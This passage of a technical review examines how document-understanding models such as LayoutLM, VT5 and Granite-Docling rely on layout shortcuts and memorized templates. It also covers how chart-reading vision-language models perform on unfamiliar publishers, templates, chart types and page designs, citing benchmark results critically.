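The FUNSD losses are less informative because only 8 of the 50 official test forms repeated a template. Even a loss of 20 points on those forms would lower the overall score by only about 3. Three of the larger layout models and two of the smaller ones scored slightly higher on the new split, which suggests that the new test forms may be a bit easier for them. The block boxes that mark entity boundaries in FUNSD work equally well on a new template, so they may also have limited the layout models' losses.

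A more mundane reason why text-only models did badly on SROIE is that they can memorize a shop's name and address, which are two of the dataset's four fields. Receipts from one shop share both strings as well as a design, so a model trained on dozens of them can learn the fields by heart. If the re-split left dates and totals unaffected, an overall fall of 8 points would mean a fall of about 16 on each of the other two fields. Laatiri and colleagues give only overall scores, which don't show how much of the loss comes from remembered names rather than remembered positions.

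### Naming a supplier that the page does not state

Tito, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of memory directly in *Privacy-Aware Document Visual Question Answering*. They wanted to know whether a model trained on a company's invoices could reveal who its suppliers were. Their model, VT5, generates answers to questions about a document from its words, their bounding boxes and the page image. They fine-tuned it on invoices from one set of suppliers and tested it on new invoices, some from those suppliers and some from others.

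With nothing hidden, VT5 answered 85.92% of questions correctly for known suppliers and 76.53% for unknown ones. Before training on any of the invoices, it scored 37.62% and 37.84% on the same two groups. The known suppliers' invoices were no easier to begin with, so the nine-point gap comes from training. The SROIE re-split lacks this control because its old and new test sets contain different receipts.

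Tito and colleagues then hid the supplier's name by blurring it in the image and deleting every recognised word that matched it exactly or approximately. In one example, the name of the television station WMTW is no longer readable on its invoice, but the model still answers "WMTW" when asked who the provider is.

The model rarely identified a supplier whose name was hidden. It correctly named 3.55% of the known suppliers (about 47 cases in 1,333) and 0.17% of the unknown ones (2 in 1,178). For e-mail addresses, it was right in 13.09% of 133 cases from known suppliers and in none of the only 8 cases from unknown suppliers. Before fine-tuning, it could not name any of the hidden suppliers, so it must have learned the names from the invoices.

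*Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models* (Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues, 2024) explains the result as a shortcut. One supplier's invoices share a layout, logo, formatting and fields, so a model can infer the supplier's name from these on an invoice it has never seen. The shortcut would give the wrong name for another company that adopted the same template.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of design. Tito and colleagues removed only the answer, and a telephone number or street address could also identify the supplier. They suspect that leftover text explains the two correct answers for unknown suppliers. In one document, from a station called KCCI, their program had failed to remove the web address "www.kcci.com". Putting one supplier's text into another supplier's design would show whether the model follows the text or the design.

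The model failed to recognize more than 96% of known suppliers once the name was removed, so recognition alone is unlikely to explain much of the nine-point gap. It may still help the model when a name is on the page but hard to read.

In another test, Tito and colleagues found a shortcut that doesn't depend on the supplier's design. They asked the model for the tax number on invoice pages from unknown suppliers, using only pages where none was printed. The model's most frequent answer, given 280 times, was the tax number of a courier company from the training set. Those invoices came from many different suppliers, so the question seems to have triggered the answer.

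Recognising a supplier is different from remembering a single document, which Pinto and colleagues tested separately. They took questions about pages in DocVQA's training set, blanked out the answers on the pages, and compared a model trained on those pages with a copy that was not. For Donut, a compact model that reads the page image directly, only the model trained on the pages gave 63 of the 4,654 answers. When they erased all the text from the images, 26 such answers remained, so the question and the look of the page were sometimes enough. Remembering a page doesn't raise a test score, because it helps only on pages from training, but recognising a supplier does when the test set contains new invoices from suppliers in the training set.

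### Scientific papers from an unfamiliar publisher

Scientific papers are better for testing the effect of layout, because a publisher's papers share a house style but seldom a title or an abstract. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Layout-Infused Language Models Robust to Layout Distribution Shifts?*, used GROTOAP2, a collection of biomedical papers in which every word has a label such as abstract, body text or page number. They looked up each paper's title in a literature database to find the journal and, from that, the publisher.

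They then held out each of four publishers in turn, which they call ACTA, BMC, PLOS and RU. They trained each model on papers from three publishers and tested it on the fourth. For comparison, they also trained the same models on the test publisher's own papers. In a further experiment, they gave the models trained on three publishers ten labelled papers from the fourth. The scores are macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the 12 labels, so page numbers count as much as body text.

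| Model | Trained on the same publisher | Trained on three others | Three others, then ten papers from the test publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.81 | 74.52 | 89.64 |
| LayoutLM | 94.33 | 74.11 | 90.14 |
| LayoutLMv2 | 94.28 | 74.65 | 90.95 |
| LayoutLMv3 | 94.58 | 76.50 | 90.28 |
| SciBERT | 94.24 | 78.86 | 90.50 |

The models lost 15–20 points on an unfamiliar publisher. The loss varied by publisher, from 6–10 points for PLOS to 27–36 points for ACTA.

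In these results, adding layout neither caused the models' difficulty with new publishers nor solved it. LayoutLM and BERT, which reads only text, finished 0.4 points apart, well within the variation between training runs, and LayoutLMv3 beat BERT by 2 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that models with layout overfit to the layouts in their training data, and point out that SciBERT, which also reads only text, did best on new publishers. But SciBERT had been pre-trained on scientific writing and the other models had not, so BERT is the better comparison for LayoutLM.

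The text-only models also received some information about layout. Chen and colleagues added markers to every model's input text to show where one visual block ends and another begins, because these markers improved all the scores. The order of the words also depends on the page design. Both the markers and the word order change with a new publisher, which may be part of the reason BERT lost 19 points.

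The scores for individual labels are stronger evidence that position matters. Page numbers lost 51.9 points, bibliographic information 25.0 and acknowledgements 22.7, while body text lost only 9.2. Because macro-F1 is the average over 12 labels, the drop for page numbers alone lowered it by more than 4 points.

Layout is the right evidence for identifying a page number, since the text "214" doesn't show what it is. But a person can find the page number in any corner because it stands alone at the edge of the page. A model that recognizes page numbers only where the publishers in its training data print them has learned a narrower rule than the task requires. These errors look more like a shortcut than the mislabelled headers in Do-GOOD do, because moving a header in that test could change its correct label.

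More varied training data helped substantially, but the gains levelled off. Chen and colleagues kept the number of training papers at about 2,000 but drew them from 25 publishers instead of three. Scores on the unfamiliar publisher rose by 9.91 points on average, more than half of the mean loss of 18.5. Going from 25 publishers to 125 added only 0.28 points.

On average, a label appeared at 65% of the possible page positions in the training data with three publishers, 75% with 25 and 78% with 125. The scores levelled off as this coverage did, which fits the idea that a model can't learn a fixed spot for page numbers once it has seen them in many places. However, papers from 25 publishers also differ more in wording than papers from three, so some of the gain may not come from layout.

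Training on ten labelled papers from the new publisher helped even more, cutting the loss to about 4 points. With those papers included, spreading the original training set over 25 publishers improved scores by only another 1.53 points. Every combination left the models at least 2 points below their scores on a familiar publisher, but a company that can label ten documents from each new source will avoid most of the loss.

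### A few templates or hundreds

The number of templates in training may also explain why results on business documents differ so widely. *VRDU* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark built from two sets of US government filings. The first contains registration forms for agents of foreign organisations. These forms use three templates, and models are trained on two and tested on the third. The second set contains invoices and receipts for political advertising, in many templates with only a few documents each. The table gives F1 after training on 200 documents. FormNet is a text-and-layout model that also passes information between neighbouring words.

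| Model | Registration forms, known templates | Registration forms, new template | Advertising forms, known templates | Advertising forms, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLM | 87.94 | 70.47 | 44.66 | 44.18 |
| LayoutLMv2 | 89.19 | 72.03 | 46.54 | 46.31 |
| LayoutLMv3 | 89.77 | 62.58 | 45.16 | 44.43 |
| FormNet | 90.51 | 77.29 | 43.23 | 42.87 |

The models score between 13 and 27 points lower on new templates for the registration forms, but less than 1 point lower for the advertising forms. The advertising scores are low throughout because the models nearly always failed to group the parts of a line item. If every type of field counts equally, the same models score about 85 on the advertising forms and lose between 0.7 and 1.5 points on new templates, so the low scores alone don't explain the small loss.

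LayoutLMv3 scored highest of the three LayoutLM versions on registration forms from known templates and by far the lowest on the new template. With 50 training documents from two templates, its score fell 34 points on the new template, and with 200 documents from the same two templates, it still fell 27 points.

With 200 documents and two templates, each template appears about 100 times in training, so a rule about exact positions is useful. It is much less useful when each template appears only a few times. This is probably part of the explanation, but the two sets also differ in other ways. The three registration templates serve different purposes: an amendment, a short form and a report on distributed material. Chen and colleagues also raise this objection, and chose papers of a single type partly to avoid it. The advertising forms may resemble one another more.

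Some errors on new templates also came from wording. On one advertising form, FormNet failed to find the television station because the new template labelled it "Station". Wang and colleagues suggest that a model could avoid this error by using the fact that the station's name, WBTW, was common in training. The model would then be relying on memorized names, which Tito and colleagues treat as a privacy risk.

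WildReceipt, a dataset of photographed receipts, has the most variety. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial Dual-Modality Graph Reasoning for Key Information Extraction*, collected 1,268 training receipts in 847 templates and 472 test receipts in 345 others. They compared shop names and searched for near-duplicate images to keep the training and test templates separate. The training set averages 1.5 receipts per template, so memorising any one design would help a model little.

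Their own model, a network much smaller than the LayoutLM family, connects each piece of text on the receipt with every other. For each pair, it receives the horizontal and vertical distances between the two boxes and their relative sizes. It scored 88.7 on the unseen templates, compared with 81.8 without this spatial information and 80.1 without the text. Layout therefore added about 7 points on unfamiliar designs, which is clearer evidence than the SROIE averages that layout can transfer. The model uses positions relative to other text, which probably transfer to a new design better than coordinates on the page. Sun and colleagues do not report scores on familiar templates, so we can't tell how much the new templates lowered the model's score.

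*Structured Layout Priors for Robust Out-of-Distribution Visual Document Understanding* (2026) fine-tuned a generative vision-language model with 258 million parameters to use a page's layout when writing out its content. On Chinese documents, which made up about 1% of the training data, using layout helped most with extracting tables. As in earlier work, the kinds of document that differed most from the training pages had the highest failure rates.

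Such results would be easier to compare if benchmarks reported scores on familiar and unfamiliar templates separately. Šimsa, Šulc and colleagues (2023), in *DocILE Benchmark for Document Information Localization and Extraction*, designed their dataset for this. They sorted 6,680 invoices and similar documents into 1,152 layout clusters according to where each type of field appears, and corrected the clusters by hand. In the test set, a quarter of the documents have layouts that never occur in training, a quarter have layouts with one to three training examples, and half have layouts with more. Three quarters of the test documents therefore have familiar layouts, much as in SROIE, and a single overall score still mixes the three groups. Unlike with SROIE, however, anyone with the cluster labels can score each group separately.

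### Names and dates on identity documents

Identity documents are the clearest case of layout helping on familiar designs and hurting on new ones. In *Lightweight Spatial Modeling for Combinatorial Information Extraction From Documents*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2024) used MIDV2020, a set of artificial identity documents with 10 templates from 10 countries, and split it by country so that every test template was new. The test set has 200 documents, presumably from only about two countries, since the original set has 100 documents per template. The table gives F1 for each field.

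| Model | Last name | First name | Date of birth | Date of issue | Date of expiry | ID number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 40.61 | 52.89 | 100.00 | 85.29 | 80.00 | 55.62 |
| LayoutLM | 47.65 | 15.10 | 100.00 | 97.96 | 80.16 | 67.97 |
| LayoutLMv2 | 47.54 | 49.91 | 87.15 | 97.56 | 77.24 | 94.18 |
| BROS | 23.31 | 23.78 | 98.50 | 70.83 | 18.27 | 85.39 |
| KNN-Former | 87.88 | 54.26 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 95.21 | 69.65 |

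BERT found every date of birth without layout information, perhaps because birth years are much earlier than the other years on a card. A model can't reliably tell a first name from a last name by the name alone, so it has to use the printed label or the position, and the position varies by country.

On new designs, LayoutLM scored 38 points below BERT for first names. Dong and colleagues also tested both models on a private collection, mostly US driving licences, which they split at random so that designs could recur. LayoutLM scored 94.71 on first names there, 18 points above BERT's 76.39. One would expect this reversal if LayoutLM had used its layout input to learn where the first name usually appears. BROS shows a similar reversal on expiry dates, beating BERT by 11 points on the private collection but trailing it by 62 on the new countries.

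These differences are large but rest on very few templates. A single country that prints the names in the opposite order could produce most of the effect on LayoutLM. The two collections also differ in language and print quality, so the comparison is rough.

An average over the six fields would have hidden the problem, because LayoutLM gained on last names, issue dates and ID numbers. Its mean is 68, compared with 69 for BERT. The SROIE and FUNSD averages could hide similar opposing effects.

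KNN-Former, Dong and colleagues' own model, also uses layout, but in a more restricted way. It links each piece of text to its nearest neighbours and counts how many links separate any two pieces. Pieces too many links apart can't influence each other. A final step assigns exactly one piece of text to each field by choosing the combination that fits best overall, so the model can't label the same date as both issue and expiry. Dong and colleagues report that both changes help. With only half a million trainable parameters, the model scored 88 on last names, where none of the others in the table reached 50. But it did much worse than LayoutLMv2 on ID numbers and got a large share of the first names wrong.

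## Measured transfer to receipts, posters and charts

The case study showed the reading-order model's links on a few receipts and posters but gave no counts. The same paper reports scores on such documents, but they measure the links' usefulness rather than their correctness. Zhang and colleagues had hand-made reading-order labels only for forms, so they could not directly score the links on other pages. Instead, they gave the links to other models as an extra input and measured whether those models became better at labelling fields and answering questions.

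The links came from the large LayoutLMv3 in the case study, which had been trained only on ROOR's scanned forms. The models that received the links were fine-tuned on each new dataset in the usual way.

### How the links enter attention

The predictor outputs pairs of segments, but a transformer works on tokens, so Zhang and colleagues turn the links into a square matrix, ρ, with a row and a column for every token. If one segment links to another, each token of the first has a 1 in the column of each token of the second. All other entries are 0. On the swimming club's form, a link from "Valid until:" to "14 May 2021" puts six 1s in the matrix (counting each word as one token), because each of the two words in the first segment pairs with all three in the second.

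In each layer, the attention that token i pays to token j is then

a_ij = exp((q_i · k_j + λρ_ij) / √d) / Σ_m exp((q_i · k_m + λρ_im) / √d),

where q and k are the layer's usual query and key vectors, d is their length, and λ is a learned weight. Each layer has its own λ. If it is 0, the links have no effect.

In most of the experiments, λ started at 10. With d = 64, the usual length in LayoutLMv3, a link adds 10/8 = 1.25 to the exponent, which multiplies the unnormalised weight by about 3.5. Suppose "until:" would otherwise attend equally to ten words, three of which form the date. The link raises the date's share of the attention from 30% to 60%.

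Fine-tuning can then raise or lower λ, which strengthens or weakens every link in that layer at once. It can also change the ordinary score q · k, which can cancel a particular false link if the words or positions make it implausible. A model fine-tuned on receipts can therefore learn how much to rely on a predictor trained only on forms. Zhang and colleagues do not report the final values of λ, which would have shown how much each model relied on the links.

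The method adds only one parameter per layer, 12 in the base LayoutLMv3 and 24 in the large one, so extra capacity is very unlikely to explain any improvement.

### Small gains on receipts

The table gives F1 for entity labelling, without the links and with them.

| Receiving model | CORD, no links | CORD, links | SROIE, no links | SROIE, links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 (base) | 95.91 | 96.72 | 94.80 | 95.65 |
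| LayoutLMv3 (large) | 96.98 | 97.29 | 96.12 | 96.59 |
| GeoLayoutLM | 98.11 | 98.52 | 96.62 | 96.97 |

The base LayoutLMv3 gained most, 0.81 points on CORD and 0.85 on SROIE. Its scores were already close to 100, so the gain on CORD removed about a fifth of its remaining shortfall. The other gains were between 0.31 and 0.47 points. All six changes were positive, so they are probably not all noise, but the smaller ones are not far above the roughly 0.2-point variation that the same group found between repeated labelling runs on FUNSD.

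Wang and colleagues, who retrained the reading-order model in 2026, found a less consistent benefit when they fed its links to models working on CORD. The large LayoutLMv3 went from 96.82 to 96.79, while GeoLayoutLM went from 96.45 to 96.89. Their setup differed from the original study's. Their appendix describes a base-size link predictor, which is weaker than the large one, and their attention formula adds a matrix for document-wide relations. Their GeoLayoutLM also started 1.66 points below the original study's, a difference several times larger than either study's gain from the links.

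Even a reliable gain would not show that the links on receipts are correct, because a link that is wrong as reading order can still help with labelling. Suppose the predictor always draws a false link from the last item's price to the word "Total". A model fine-tuned on 800 receipts with that link could learn that the word it points to comes just before the total. SROIE is especially susceptible to this, because most of its test receipts share a template with a training receipt, and a predictor that relies on layout should make much the same mistakes on both.

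### Questions about documents and infographics

The gains were larger for question answering, where the receiving model was a base LayoutLMv3 joined to a decoder that writes out the answer. Its ANLS rose from 69.13 to 73.53 on DocVQA and from 22.62 to 29.20 on InfographicVQA. (The paper prints the InfographicVQA gain as 6.48, but the two scores differ by 6.58.) The posters in the case study came from InfographicVQA, so the scores on that dataset are the closest thing to a measurement on posters.

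Both gains start from a weak model. An ordinary LayoutLMv3 of the same size scores 78.76 on DocVQA, five points above the version with links. For InfographicVQA, *Capability-Routed Visual Retrieval and Evidence Threading for Long-Context Document Question Answering* (2026) repeats the original dataset paper's scores of 27.2 for LayoutLM and 98.0 for people. The links therefore raised a weak model to about two points above the 2021 LayoutLM baseline.

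Still, the 4.4-point gain on DocVQA is notable because LayoutLMv3's score there did not change when He and colleagues deleted its layout input. The gain suggests that information about page structure can help on this dataset, at least for a model that isn't already using it well. It is unclear how the links helped. According to the paper's appendix, only the decoder used them, but ρ describes pairs of input tokens, which pass through the encoder.

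Zhang and colleagues also report gains on WTQ, a set of questions about tables, and on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs. Scores rose less on TextVQA than on the other three datasets. They describe most of its images as book covers with a few lines of text in a simple top-to-bottom order, so that links add little, and reasonably conclude that the benefit comes from the links and not from the altered attention formula. Neither paper reports a sharper control, in which the links come from a crude geometric rule such as "the closest box to the right". If those links helped just as much, the trained predictor would add nothing beyond the shortcut that the case study seemed to reveal.

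### A receiver that was not fine-tuned

Wang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the links in the prompt, as short statements that one numbered element follows another. GPT-4o was not fine-tuned on these datasets with the links present, so it could not learn from examples when to ignore them.

| Input to GPT-4o | DocVQA, no links | DocVQA, links | InfographicVQA, no links | InfographicVQA, links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
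| Recognised text | 80.35 | 81.36 | 50.83 | 52.70 |
| Page image | 91.89 | 92.53 | 76.30 | 76.61 |

With recognised text alone, the links from the form-trained model raised scores by 1 to 2 points. If the two prompts were otherwise alike, this is modest evidence that the links contain useful information even for a reader that has not adapted to their faults.

The gains with the page image are doubtful. In a separate comparison in the same paper, GPT-4o scored 91.89 and 76.30 with the image alone, and 92.53 and 76.61 with the image and the recognised text but no links. Unless the set-ups with and without links happened to give identical results on both datasets, the improvement came from adding the text, not the links.

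In two worked examples, the answer was wrong with links from the form-trained model and right with links that GPT-4o had proposed itself. One example is a DocVQA page with the question "What is the total amount?", and the other is an infographic that gives the percentage of running injuries that are stress fractures. Wang and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the advantage of their own method, so the examples don't show how often the form-trained model's links cause errors.

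They also ran a test on whole datasets. They rearranged each document's words to follow the predicted links, converted the result into an embedding, and measured its cosine similarity to an embedding of the question. A higher similarity means the document's text looks more relevant to the question.

| Word order | DocVQA | InfographicVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.84 | 47.74 |
| From the form-trained model's links | 35.66 | 43.80 |
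| From GPT-4o's links | 36.26 | 46.53 |

The form-trained model's order made almost no difference to embedding similarity on DocVQA's industry documents but lowered it by 4 points on infographics. This is the pattern to expect if its links were worse on infographics than on pages more like its training forms. The evidence is indirect, because embedding similarity is a crude measure of reading order and GPT-4o's links also lowered it on infographics. Still, the drop contrasts with the gain of 6.58 on the same dataset when the receiving model had been fine-tuned with the links.

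### Predicted links against hand-labelled links

Forms are the only documents here for which both predicted and hand-labelled links exist. Zhang and colleagues gave each kind to GeoLayoutLM on EC-FUNSD.

| Links supplied | Entity labelling (F1) | Entity linking (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.62 | 86.18 |
| Predicted | 83.96 | 86.56 |
| Hand-labelled | 84.34 | 87.42 |

The predicted links gave a little under half the benefit of the hand-labelled links in labelling (0.34 of 0.72 points) and a little under a third in entity linking (0.38 of 1.24 points). Errors in the links therefore appear to remove much of the benefit, even on familiar forms.

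The shortfall may also have arisen because the predictor had already trained on the forms used to fine-tune GeoLayoutLM, since ROOR and EC-FUNSD share their forms and their split. Its links on those forms were presumably close to perfect, while its F1 on the test forms was only 82.38. GeoLayoutLM would then have learned to rely on the links more than their accuracy at test time justified. On receipts, every page is new to the predictor, so the links are about equally noisy in fine-tuning and in testing. A model that receives them can learn how much to rely on them, which may be why imperfect links still helped there.

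These fractions are only a rough guide. In a similar comparison by Wang and colleagues, GeoLayoutLM scored 85.51 in entity linking without links, 86.45 with predicted links and 86.71 with hand-labelled ones, so predicted links gave more than three quarters of the gain from hand-labelled links. The large LayoutLMv3's scores barely differed across the three conditions, at 78.66, 78.70 and 78.94.

The base LayoutLMv3 benefited much more clearly. With hand-labelled links, its entity-linking score rose from 67.47 to 73.64 in the original study. An answer often directly follows its question in reading order, so a correct link between the two nearly provides what the model has to predict.

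In the 2026 study, the same model's score rose from 61.11 to 64.34 with hand-labelled links, and to 65.33 with links that GPT-4o proposed from the text and boxes. GPT-4o's links matched the human ones poorly (an F1 of 30.25), yet they helped at least as much. A higher score therefore doesn't show that the links give the correct reading order.

### Two ways to get a chart wrong

None of these experiments scores charts separately, although InfographicVQA contains some. The relevant work on charts from 2025 and 2026 mostly tests vision-language models that take the whole image as input.

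A model can fail on a chart by misreading a bar's value or by matching a label to the wrong bar. If the club's membership chart had no printed numbers, a reader would have to judge each bar against an axis. A model that found the adults' bar but read it as 58 instead of 65 would have misread the value. A model that answered 42 would probably have matched the label to the juniors' bar. The reading-order model's mistakes in the case study were of this second kind, since it linked texts at the same height and never had to read a bar.

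Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Graphical Perception in Large Multimodal Models*, provide the best material for separating the two. They took 1,000 small datasets of at most five data points, drew each as 14 types of chart, and asked ten kinds of question about every chart. Because the data and questions were the same for every chart type, a model that understood all the charts should have scored about the same on each. The four models they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

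GPT-4o answered 85.0% of questions correctly on bar charts with printed numbers, but 69.1% on pie charts. The accuracy of the smaller Phi-3.5-Vision varied by up to 28.9 points between chart types. ChartAssistant, a model trained specifically on charts, did relatively well on bar charts with printed numbers, and bar charts made up 44.3% of its training data.

GPT-4o's errors on pie charts seem to come partly from trouble matching numbers to names. It scored 93% when asked for the range of the values, which requires finding the largest and smallest numbers but not what they belong to. It scored 46.3% when asked to put the items in order, which requires matching every number to its name. Ordering is generally harder, but that alone does not explain the drop, because GPT-4o was fairly consistent across all ten tasks on bar charts with printed numbers.

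Removing the printed numbers mostly causes misreading:

| Model | Bar, numbers printed | Bar, no numbers | Line, numbers printed | Line, no numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.0 | 53.4 | 72.6 | 42.8 |
| InternVL2 | 57.6 | 45.9 | 46.4 | 33.0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 52.2 | 32.4 | 44.7 | 26.0 |
| ChartAssistant | 36.6 | 33.9 | 28.5 | 25.9 |

To find out what went wrong, the researchers took 100 pairs of bar charts and marked by hand the regions needed to look up one value. They then blanked out each of 144 regions in turn and recorded how much the model's output changed. If the most influential regions covered the marked ones well enough, they counted the model as having found the right place.

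On charts without printed numbers, InternVL2 gave 46 wrong answers, and in 34 of them it had used the right part of the chart. With printed numbers, it gave 19 wrong answers, 13 of them from the right part. The model had therefore used the right part of the chart in 21 of the 27 additional errors. This is good evidence of misreading, although a model could be sensitive to the right bar and axis and still connect them incorrectly.

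Scoring by value can also hide relational errors. In one example, InternVL2 was asked for the share of travellers who visit historical locations but used the neighbouring bar, which showed fine dining. Its answer of 0.4 counted as correct because the true value was 0.411 and the rules allowed an error of 5%. On the club's chart, a model that confused juniors (42) with seniors (41) would also be marked correct.

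Small changes in how a chart is drawn can affect accuracy as much as a change of chart type. GPT-4o scored 53.4% on ordinary bars without numbers, where length, area and position all represent the value. It scored 22.9% when only length and position represented the value, and 27.7% when shading was added to the ordinary bars and also represented it. Length and position encoded the value in every version, so these drops look more like dependence on the usual appearance of a bar chart than an effect of layout.

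### Moving one element of a chart

One experiment changes the position of a single element and nothing else, though it uses much simpler models. In *Generalization of CNNs on Relational Reasoning with Bar Charts* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the researchers trained image networks to estimate the ratio between the lengths of two bars, each marked with a dot. They trained a network on 60,000 images for each of five bar-chart designs, then varied one property at a time, including the thickness of the bars' outlines and the positions of the title and the dots.

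The networks were extremely accurate on familiar charts. They scored between −2.52 and −1.91 on the paper's error measure, which is the average of log₂(error + 0.125), with error in percentage points. A score of −2.5 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.05 points. People in an earlier experiment on simpler charts scored 1.4, which corresponds to an error of about 2.5 points.

Making the outlines one pixel thicker or thinner changed the score on one stacked design from −2.5 to 4.0. A score of 4.0 corresponds to a typical error of about 16 points. Moving the title to the far left also changed the results substantially on two of the stacked designs, although the title is irrelevant to the ratio.

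The dots work like labels, because a network has to relate each dot to its bar. Shifting them slightly caused large errors on four of the five designs. In the fifth, the marked bars were always the bottom two, and Cui and colleagues speculate that the network could find them without using the dots, which fits the results well. On the other four, the networks seem to have learned what a dot in its usual place means, so a slightly shifted dot no longer picked out the right bar. This is a layout shortcut based on the position of a dot relative to its bar. It may not carry over to large vision-language models, which have seen far more varied charts.

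### Familiar charts with new data

Newer models can also fail on a chart whose type and general layout have not changed. In *Chartographer*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) converted charts from three benchmarks into code that draws them, then produced ten versions of each with different data. They kept the chart type and the question where possible and recomputed the answer. The final set covers 440 questions, and the models tested include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from early 2026.

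The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, for the nine proprietary models.

| Benchmark | Original chart | Redrawn, same data | Redrawn, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 91.6 | 92.2 | 88.6 |
| CharXiv | 59.2 | 65.0 | 61.6 |
| ChartMuseum | 56.7 | 57.1 | 44.7 |

Redrawing the charts did not itself hurt performance, so the 12-point drop on ChartMuseum comes from the new data. When a proprietary model had answered the original ChartMuseum question correctly, it gave the correct answer for the new data 57.9% of the time and a new wrong answer 32.7% of the time. In the remaining 9.4% of cases it repeated its old answer, which could mean that it had memorized the original chart. Some of the original correct answers must have been lucky guesses, but luck does not explain all the failures, since 67.3% of those by five GPT models recurred when the researchers ran the test two more times.

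Models did best when the answer depended on printed text. In one example, they had to combine party labels with printed seat numbers, and all the models shown moved correctly from 47 to 72. They did worse when they had to interpret drawn marks. In another example, a line peaked at a month whose name was missing from the axis. GPT-5.4 worked out the month, while the other models shown picked nearby text. Their error resembles the reading-order model's tendency to link to the nearest element, but this is a single example, and the correct label was not available to choose.

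*Chartographer* shows that accuracy can fall by 12 points even when the type and layout of the chart are held constant, so a similar fall elsewhere on an unfamiliar type need not be due to layout.

### Chart types missing from training

Unfamiliar chart types are common in practice. The survey *Multimodal Information Fusion for Chart Understanding* (2026) finds that research has concentrated on bar, line, pie, scatter and area charts and histograms, and has neglected many other types, including box plots, network graphs and flow diagrams.

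*CycleChart* (2025) describes a model trained mainly on simple line charts, bar charts and grids of small charts, and shows selected examples of its answers on scientific figures from CharXiv, including some chart types absent from its training. The model correctly matched a subtle colour to a category on a map-like population graphic. On a box plot, it could not distinguish the median line from other horizontal lines. It failed to identify which mark carried the answer, which is different from misreading a value or simply pairing a label with the wrong mark. On a dense chart, it made a small misreading, estimating 39 where the true value was 40. The paper gives no accuracy for unseen chart types as a group.

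*Effective Training Data Synthesis for Improving MLLM Chart Understanding* (2025) raised the number of chart types in the training data from 5 to 29 while keeping the number of images the same, and accuracy on CharXiv rose steadily. This parallels the finding that papers from 25 publishers make better training data than papers from three. But the added chart types bring new marks and conventions as well as new layouts, so the gain can't be attributed to layout alone.

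Part of the difficulty with infographics seems to be dividing the page into its elements. *InfoDet* (2025) supplied vision-language models with the charts and pictorial elements that a separate detector had found. Results improved on infographics and on images with several charts, but stayed about the same on plain single charts. Without the detector, the models presumably did not separate charts reliably and could attach text from one chart to another.

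None of these studies isolates layout as the reason a vision-language model pairs a label with the wrong bar. Changing a bar chart to a pie chart moves the labels, but it also replaces lengths with angles. A direct test would keep the same bars, names and printed numbers in the club's chart but move the names from under the bars to a list at the side, with a line from each name to its bar. If a model's answer for the number of adult members then changed from 65 to 42, the new layout would be the only possible cause.

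## Tests of generative vision-language models on unfamiliar pages

LayoutLMv3 receives a bounding box for every word, so it can easily learn a rule about coordinates. A vision-language model receives only the page image and has to infer positions from the pixels. Position is therefore harder to use as a cue, but the model still has to locate text on the page before it can read it, and an unfamiliar design can make that more difficult.

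### Finding a region before reading it

*Structured Layout Priors for Robust Out-of-Distribution Visual Document Understanding*, by El Hachem, Nassar and colleagues, splits page conversion into two steps. The model must find a region and identify its type, such as a heading, a paragraph or a table, before it can transcribe the contents. Granite-Docling, the 258-million-parameter model they started from, does both in a single stream of output, writing a type tag, four coordinates and then the words for each region. If it misses a region, those words never appear, and if it labels a table as a paragraph, the rows and columns are lost.

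El Hachem and colleagues moved the first step out of the model. A separate detector finds the regions, and their software adds them to the prompt in the same markup that the model writes. Positions run from 0 to 500, half the scale of LayoutLM's grid. For the swimming club's form, the added lines would amount to:

- heading: 50, 60, 165, 70
- text: 50, 80, 215, 90
- text: 50, 100, 215, 110

The last line is the region that contains "Valid until: 14 May 2021". The prompt doesn't include those words, so the model still has to read them from the image.

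The model still receives the whole page. Some other parsers, including Dolphin and GLM-OCR, read each detected region as a separate crop, so they lose anything the detector misses. On ordinary pages, the extra lines add a median of 74 tokens to the prompt, and processing takes about 15% longer.

### Three quarters of the text missing

The researchers compared the original model with their fine-tuned version on two datasets. DocLayNet contains the kinds of pages both models were trained on, while NoveltySet contains about 10,000 pages with structures absent from training. Edit distance measures how much of the output would have to change to make it a perfect copy, from 0 for none of it to 1 for all of it.

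| Pages | Regions in the prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | no | 91 | 83 | 84 | 0.29 |
| Familiar | yes | 92 | 83 | 85 | 0.27 |
| New | no | 94 | 26 | 37 | 0.78 |
| New | yes | 95 | 90 | 92 | 0.39 |

On the new pages, most of what the original model wrote was correct, but it left out about three quarters of the text. At those rates, it would write about 277 words for a 1,000-word page, 260 of them correct. Including the regions in the prompt raised recall to 90 and F1 from 37 to 92.

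Granite-Docling's problem is nearly the opposite of the one Zhang and colleagues diagnosed in their reading-order model, which had exact boxes and apparently relied on them too much. Granite-Docling had too little usable layout information and did better when given more. It may still have learned a shortcut in the first step, by looking for regions only where its training pages had them, but the experiment doesn't test this.

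Even with regions in the prompt, the model still had some trouble with layout. F1 was higher on the new pages than on the familiar ones, but edit distance was worse (0.39 against 0.27). If F1 ignores word order here, the model may have found nearly all the words but written more of them in the wrong order than it did on the familiar pages.

On the Chinese pages of OmniDocBench, a public benchmark for converting pages to text, the table score rose from 1 to 36 out of 100. It compares the predicted table with the correct one, cell by cell and row by row. The score for structure alone rose from 1 to 43. The model still transcribed running text poorly, with an edit distance of 0.62, so the regions helped it reproduce table structure more than read Chinese.

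The original model also did surprisingly badly on the benchmark's English pages. Its edit distance for text was 0.78, while SmolDocling, a 2025 model of about the same size, scored 0.26. With regions in the prompt, the distance fell from 0.78 to 0.17. Part of the gain may therefore come from fixing a weakness specific to this model, such as stopping too early.

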